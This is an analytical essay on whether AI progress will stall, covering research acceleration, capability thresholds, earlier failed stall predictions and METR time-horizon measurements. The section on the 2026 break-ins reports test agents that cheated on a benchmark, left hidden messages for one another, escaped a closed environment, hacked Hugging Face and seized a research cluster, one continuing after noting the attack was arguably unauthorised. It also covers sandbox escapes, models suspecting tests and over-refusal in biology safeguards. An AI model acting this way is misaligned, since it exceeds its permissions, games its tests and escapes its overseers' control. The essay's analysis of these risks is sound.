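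The speed-up may not last. With b = 1 and c = 0.7, a one-off increase in research effort to 2.7 times its old level would double the pace immediately. As A rose and improvements got harder, the pace would fall back towards its original level unless effort kept growing. A year of rapid progress can therefore come from a feedback loop that will later fade. To tell whether a loop will fade, researchers would need to check whether each new generation of models adds enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty.

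METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments over the next 12 months. This part of the assessment bears most directly on Thorstad's and Naam's arguments, but METR had little confidence in it because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A one-year outlook is also too short to tell us much about the limits on power and chips that could constrain AI development around 2030.

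The assessment is hard to generalise because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has been improving fastest. METR was less certain about broader and vaguer work. It also thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has at times understated gains in real-world impact.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence means the public has to trust METR's judgement.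 Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were unsure how to put it together, so it seems unwise to count it for either side.

There is little sign that Anthropic was exaggerating how much AI was speeding up its research, although it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November and a story about rapid progress might attract investors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR had also been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did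 not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak evidence. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks.

### A fading loop and the stall view

Naam and Garicano both doubt an intelligence explosion but expect very large changes. Naam's disagreement with those who expect an explosion is about whether superintelligence could arrive suddenly. People who doubt an explosion are often cited as if they expected AI progress to stop.

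Even a feedback loop that cannot sustain itself would make a lack of compute less likely to stall progress. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would keep progress at about 44% of its earlier speed. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from a threefold to a ninefold gain each year, progress would continue at about 88% of its earlier speed, since ln 9 / ln 12 is 0.88. That rate probably would not last, because a fixed supply of chips would also limit experiments, but faster algorithmic progress could offset much of the slowdown for a year or two.

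A temporary speed-up would also raise the level at which AI stopped. If progress ran at twice its earlier pace from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 and then stopped, AI would end up at the level the old trend would have reached at the end of 2030, because those two years would bring as much progress as four at the old pace.

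## The view that dangers grow with each gain in capability

According to the graded-risk view, serious dangers arrive gradually as capabilities grow, with or without superintelligence. People who hold this view can accept every argument for a ceiling, a shortage or a fading feedback loop and still think progress may stall too late to prevent these dangers.

People who hold this view start from the fact that each kind of harm requires only certain abilities, and so has its own danger level (D). Developers would almost certainly pass many of these levels on the way to superintelligence.

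The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, takes a similar view. It sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It lists loss of control over AI, along with several risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, that do not require a system that outperforms people overall.

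The economics writer Noah Smith takes up the same question in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), where he doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid, steady progress already under way. In about three years, AI went from struggling to add numbers to solving a problem that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

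Smith also argues that gradual gains in ability can have sudden effects. Businesses usually adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and its effects then arrive quickly, as they did with electrification. He is writing about the economy, but the same should be true of crime. A hacking tool that fails halfway through an attack is worth little to a criminal, but a slightly better one that completes it could be worth a great deal.

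His essay is a better answer to people who expect steady progress than to those who expect progress to stop. Smith thinks AI will become superhuman in most areas within a fairly small number of years. If it stopped improving next month, his argument would no longer apply, and the graded-risk view would have to rest on what AI can already do.

### Harms that build up slowly

In some versions of the view, the danger builds up gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which harms that people usually treat as social or ethical problems add up until they pass a critical point. For example, years of AI-written fraud might lead people to ignore official messages, while hospitals come to depend on a few automated systems. A cyberattack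 that a country could once have coped with might then do lasting damage.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that protecting people would depend largely on how society introduces AI and supports them, since no single system or event causes the harm.

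Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop this idea furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less, and people lose much of their influence over them. This doesn't require a hostile AI system, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it could occur "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities".

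That phrase describes the size of each step, and the steps could still add up to a large change. A government could do without its citizens' work only if AI could do most of it, which is close to the definition of AGI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both papers, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection seems fair. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit argue well that a catastrophe need not be sudden, but if AI stopped improving today, it would probably not be capable enough for the worst outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The claim that a stall may come too late needs evidence about particular abilities.

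### Thresholds that developers set

AI companies have built the graded-risk view into their safety rules through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a developer names in advance and ties to required safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for cyberattack, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its rules, a model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical if it could open up new ones, and neither level requires general superintelligence.

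In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cyberattack, with a report on its safety tests, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two more followed in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both also reach High for biological and chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to reach High for self-improvement.

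Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in browser software, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems when Irregular, a security firm, tested it. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest tasks.

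The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a more realistic test called Zero Energy, which simulates an attack on a small company network with hardened security. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it has no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Smith's argument about adoption would lead one to expect this kind of jump between two generations of models.

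The result overstates what a real attacker could do. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public versions have. A real attacker would have to get around those safeguards, find a way in, and avoid any security team on duty.

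But a low price can make up for a low success rate. If we assume, for illustration, that only one real company in a hundred is as vulnerable as the simulated one, an attacker would spend about $16,800 ($168 / 0.01) for each success, not counting the cost of getting in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

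### What Anthropic found about biology and chemistry

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the job of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

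Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for its next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes part of the evidence. Teams of experts had 16 hours to produce a research plan with the model's help, in one case about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. So AI was saving experts a lot of time but not yet replacing their judgement.

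Mowshowitz agrees with the decision about CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never said what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because a company that wants to sell a model has an incentive to decide that the model falls short of a threshold. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for new weapons and for the automation of AI research. There may be good reasons for such changes, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell how close a model is to a fixed level of danger.

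Reaching a threshold affects who can use a model and for what. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, but a less capable model answers requests for help with high-risk tasks in biology or hacking. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted, though its enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through a tool that scans their code for flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities "to cause serious damage".

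These safeguards hinder legitimate research. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in August because it was refusing too many harmless ones, while still barring work such as virology. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that when SecureBio switched off the outer filters on an early version, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI corrected this, and the updated version refused every such request. SecureBio found no distinct step change in the model's biological abilities.

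### The break-ins of 2026

The best-known evidence for the graded-risk view comes from tests OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well several of its models could hack. The closed test environments were supposed to keep agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another in a shared software library and used its connection to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Over the following week, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

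OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and one team saw some of the forbidden activity later that month. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand how serious it was and allowed the tests to resume. An alarm led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.

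The agents did little damage compared with what their access would have allowed. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) writes that they reached five customer datasets, a database and internal credentials, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it had shipped. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data and products.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. They had read online that the test also checked how an answer was found, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find something that would satisfy the check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not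 have improved their scores.

In one case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that an attack on an outside company was arguably unauthorised, but it continued. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects that other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon have similar abilities.

The break-in did not require superintelligence, or even the best model of 2026. The model mainly responsible was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test. A model can therefore fail that test and still help break into a real company, at least when many agents can share what they find over several days.

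Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions from "very low" to "low", and cites these disclosures as the reason in its September system card.

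### Whether these were ordinary security failures

Several commentators think the break-ins are stronger evidence of poor security than of dangerous AI. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes it to failed governance. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are to be expected in complex systems where one failure quickly leads to another.

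The facts largely support them. OpenAI had trained the agents in a way that rewarded undetected cheating, given them tasks that may have had no solution, and put them in a closed environment that leaked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the main model was a prototype the company never intended to release, and that the agents ran without the safeguards in the versions customers use. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* compares such tests to test flights, in which engineers push an aircraft to its limits to see what fails. It says that every prominent incident happened in such tests, and that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards.

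This is a good reason not to expect ChatGPT to attack companies, but it is a weaker objection to the graded-risk view, which says only that AI can be dangerous well before it is superintelligent. If careless security and a model from mid-2026 are enough for a break-in at a real company, the level of capability needed for that harm is low, and carelessness is common. Some people will also remove the safeguards on purpose. The same Breakthrough Journal article argues that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage, and that debate about human extinction distracts from how people might misuse AI. The article rejects talk of superintelligent agents but agrees with the graded-risk view on this point.

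Attackers are also using AI outside tests. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack put some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days. Engadget doesn't say how much the AI contributed, and human hackers have caused similar outages for decades.

A better objection is that danger does not always increase with ability. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened closed environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Each model was more capable than the one before, but the share of scenarios in which it used files or credentials from outside fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

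This large improvement in five months suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away once they look for it. Some of the improvement may be misleading, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. This training also does nothing to stop a criminal who wants the model to break in.

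### Whether defences can keep up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the graded-risk view. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They argue that an ability causes harm only when someone uses it in a setting where nothing stops them, so the harm depends on deployment and defences as well as on the model. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and banks' payment checks are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, which they expect to work better than trying to control who has powerful AI.

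A September 2026 note on aisnakeoil, their Substack account, applies the same idea to AI research. It predicts that people will keep doing the parts of the work that nobody can specify as a task. If people keep enough points of oversight and invest enough in control, "increasing AI capabilities doesn't have to be bad for safety". The note makes an exception for AI that improves itself with no people involved, which it describes as a more important target for regulation than superintelligence.

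The crux is whether defences improve faster than threats. Suppose that AI stops improving and that the chance of some particular disaster is then 2% a year. If it stays at 2%, the chance of at least one such disaster within T years is

1 − 0.98ᵀ,

which is 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. If better defences halve the yearly chance every five years, the total over thirty years is only 18%, and it hardly rises after that. (The figures are invented.) A stall leaves the graded-risk view with much less to worry about if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about resilience.

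Their case is strongest in software, because defenders can use the same AI as attackers. Mozilla has spent the year searching its Firefox browser for flaws with successive Claude models. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round left fewer and subtler flaws to find, but that Mythos 5.2 found flaws roughly twice as fast as Mythos 5.1. As long as models keep improving, whoever gets the next one first can find flaws that everyone else missed. If progress stalled, that advantage would end, and defenders could eventually fix everything the best available model could find.

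Users would still have to install fixes for the flaws that AI finds. Mozilla can update Firefox for most of its users within days, but a hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago. AI can find a flaw in its software in an afternoon, but the hospital may have to wait until its next budget to replace the scanner.

The delay is longer in biology. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it. This may well be true, but designing a vaccine doesn't make it available. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, after most of a year of testing and manufacturing. The slow feedback that Mukunda expects to limit AI's benefits would also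 limit this defence.

OpenAI's experience is also a warning about oversight, because its agents repeatedly reached the internet over almost two months despite the people and alarms in place. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the company had not invested enough in oversight, which OpenAI more or less admits. But if a company with OpenAI's money and expertise did not meet their condition, it is hard to be confident that a town council or a small manufacturer will.

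### What novices managed in a laboratory

The most direct evidence against the view that AI becomes dangerous in biology at an early level of capability comes from a randomised trial. Language models had already outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory work, but those tests did not measure whether a novice could do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that also have dangerous uses. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without.

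This result is important because it comes from the largest public trial of its kind, and because the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which group was which. It suggests that a model's score on a biology test poorly predicts how much the model helps a beginner. Much laboratory skill comes from practice, and many beginners may not know what to ask.

However, so few people finished that we can't learn much from the trial about the size of any effect. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences were small enough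 to be due to chance.

The trial is compatible with Anthropic's finding about CB-1, because that finding concerned models released about a year later and people with some technical background. But the finding is a judgement based mostly on tests of the models, and the trial gives reason to doubt how well such tests predict what people can do. A similar trial with models from 2026 would be the best way to settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one.

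### What a stall at today's level would leave

If AI never improved beyond its level at the end of 2026, some dangers would disappear and others would remain.

| Harm | Effect of a permanent stall at the level of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Takeover by a superintelligent system | Prevents it |
| New weapons that need rare expertise | Probably prevents AI from supplying the expertise, if Anthropic is right about CB-2 |
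| Help with making known weapons | Leaves it, to an uncertain degree |
| Automated cyberattacks | Leaves them, but gives defenders time to catch up |
| Agents that break out of their limits | Leaves them, though developers can reduce them |
| Fraud and manipulation | Leaves them |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Prevents the most extreme form |

A stall in AI progress would be very valuable, since it would prevent the outcomes that could kill the most people or last the longest. Sceptics are right that the worst fears depend on further progress. Societies have survived the remaining harms in other forms, although AI may make them cheaper to inflict and more frequent. Fraud is an example, because AI already persuades people in writing better than professional canvassers do.

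Some of these harms would grow for a while even if the best models stopped improving. Today the leading companies can refuse dangerous requests and close a criminal's account. But other developers would catch up, and some would publish models that anyone could download and run without safeguards. The number of people with access to the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra would then keep rising for years.

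The table also assumes that progress stops now, while most people who expect a slowdown expect it later. The row about new weapons depends most on when progress stops. Graders estimated that, without AI, it would take 15 working days to reproduce the plans that expert teams made with Mythos 5.2, and 8.4 days to reproduce those made with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Mythos belongs to a more powerful line of models, which explains part of the difference, so the gap doesn't measure seven weeks of progress. But a forecaster who expects progress to stall at the end of 2028 is allowing two more years of improvement, and would need a reason to think that no model will reach CB-2 in that time.

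## How earlier predictions of a stall turned out

AI researchers have made bold forecasts since the field began, and others have predicted its failure for almost as long. Many of the dates in both sets of predictions have now passed, so we can compare how accurate they were.

### The setbacks of the 1970s and 1980s

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, told their funder to expect "a significant advance" from ten men working for two months, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and machines still cannot do all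 the work that people can.

In the early 1970s, the British government's main science funder asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion on AI research. He reported in 1973 that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised. He gave a technical reason, the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with each added element, so a program that can handle a toy problem fails on a real one. Britain then limited its support for AI to a few universities, and the American military's research agency cut its AI spending at about the same time.

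Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, the second of two periods that researchers call AI winters. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to jobs such as configuring computer orders. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed in unexpected cases, and in 1987 the market collapsed for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs.

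The sceptics of the time were right for decades, while some of their colleagues were far too optimistic. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists taken in 1972, the year before Lighthill's report. In it, 17% expected computers with adult human intelligence in about 20 years, around 1992, and another 19% expected them in about 50 years, around 2022.

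Both AI winters ended after roughly five to ten years, and they reduced funding more than they slowed research. Chess programs, for instance, kept improving throughout. Neural networks, the method behind today's AI, had lost most of their support even before Lighthill's report. The winters are good evidence that AI can disappoint its funders for years at a time, and that nobody can tell during a winter which abandoned method will work later.

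Predictions of "never" are harder to score because they can be refuted but not confirmed. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth AI workshop, 41% of 123 respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts by what year AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and 4.1% answered "never". Much of the difference probably comes from what the surveys asked, since a machine can do a profession without simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

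### Three walls since 2022

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He began with a failed forecast by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Marcus argued that making networks larger would not make them trustworthy, and he made the same case for symbolic methods that he makes today.

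ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that. Marcus has since said, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that his essay was about the limits of "pure scaling", and that many recent advances come from symbolic tools such as code interpreters. This fairly describes his argument and much of what happened after 2024, and his complaint about reliability has held up better than the claim in his headline. His account fits the first year after the essay less well, because GPT-4 was mostly a bigger network trained on more data and was much better than its predecessor.

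The next reports of a stall came in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's upcoming model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training had levelled off. These reports seem to have been accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest improvement for its cost.

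Progress came from other methods. OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, a reasoning model that relied on reinforcement learning. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that over the following months the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%, and the best on FrontierMath from about 10% to 25%, largely without larger training runs. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend to early 2024, when people were already talking about a wall. The reporters were right about one method, but readers were wrong if they concluded that AI had stopped improving.

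GPT-5 caused the same reaction in August 2025, after OpenAI had raised expectations very high. *The New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported METR's first measurement on the day of the release. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released less than four months earlier. At that rate the time horizon would double about every six and a half months, which is close to the trend since 2019. GPT-5 was disappointing only compared with the faster recent trend or with what OpenAI had led people to expect.

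Six months later, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a guess, made shortly before that model's release, that the record would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. By May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

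Claims that AI cannot do some particular task have fared badly too. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, writes that many prominent claims of this kind quickly proved false, and that it has become hard to build a benchmark that AI does not soon master. But people remember the claims that failed better than those that have held up so far, such as LeCun's about domestic robots.

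### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell warns in *Human Compatible* against betting on the limits of human ingenuity, and his favourite example is a failed dismissal of nuclear power. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning. He went for a walk, and while crossing a street he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms.

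The story is true, but it is a single case, and Russell chose it because the expert was proved wrong so quickly. Someone on the other side could cite Simon's 1965 prediction, or the physicists who since the 1950s have expected fusion power within a few decades. Finding out how often experts are wrong to dismiss a technology would require a list of dismissals compiled by someone who didn't know how each turned out.

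The story of the 24 hours also leaves out how much physicists still had to discover. Rutherford was right about every reaction then known, and the element Szilard first had in mind could not sustain a chain reaction. Physicists needed the discovery of uranium fission in 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech. Still, the story shows that a great expert's confidence, without a proof, is not enough reason to consider a discovery very unlikely. Russell's argument against the sentence in the AI100 report depends only on that point.

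### What time horizons can and cannot show

METR's time horizons are the most quoted evidence that AI has not stalled. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the rounded figures for the models in the first three columns below, and the last column is derived from them.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
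| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

(GPT-5's figure is higher than the one METR first published because METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons in January with a larger set of tasks.)

The last row is much less certain than it looks. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the final doubling time could be anything from about six weeks to eight months. To see why, consider the curve that METR fits to each model's results,

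Pr[success] = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Todd's figures for Opus 4.6, 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, imply that β is about 0.53. On that curve the model would still succeed 40% of the time on a task of 30 hours, which he gives as the longest in METR's set. METR therefore has almost no tasks that the model reliably fails, and without failures it cannot tell where the curve crosses 50%. Nor does METR know exactly how hard its long tasks are, since it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31.

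The same formula puts Opus 4.6's 95% time horizon at about three minutes, which supports Marcus's objection that 50% is a low bar. The three-minute figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a few faulty short tasks could pull it down. But a company that needs work to be right 95% of the time has reason to be less impressed by the 14-hour horizon at 50% than headline writers were.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, that factor equals only about five months of progress.

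However, the same multiple is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the easy stretch lies between GPT-4 and o1, where the table shows the slowest growth. If the later estimates are roughly right, AI covered the harder stretch faster, so the finding does not help the sceptics.

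### Tidy tasks and real work

A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. METR scored its original tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times come from a small group of people, largely from METR's own professional circle.

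METR has responded with harder and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

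Companies have begun to publish figures from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for unclear instructions, and 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks predict task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

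OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more encouraging. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four figures helps reconcile the two accounts. By this rough calculation, the length of task on which the agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. But the length on which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. If that is right, OpenAI's agents have been getting better at long tasks much faster than they have been becoming reliable. OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different kinds of work as they improved, which would distort both estimates.

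Epoch AI found a similar gap between scores and usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### The capabilities index and two hard tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index can keep rising after models master any one of its benchmarks. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of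 METR's 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

Points on the index have no meaning outside the index, and the overall score doesn't show differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Still, the index covers a wider range than METR's tasks, and it shows no stall up to autumn 2026.

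Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in many of them, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The corrections can't plausibly explain a rise that large. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The score will now be flat because it has almost no room to rise, and on a graph this will look like a stall.

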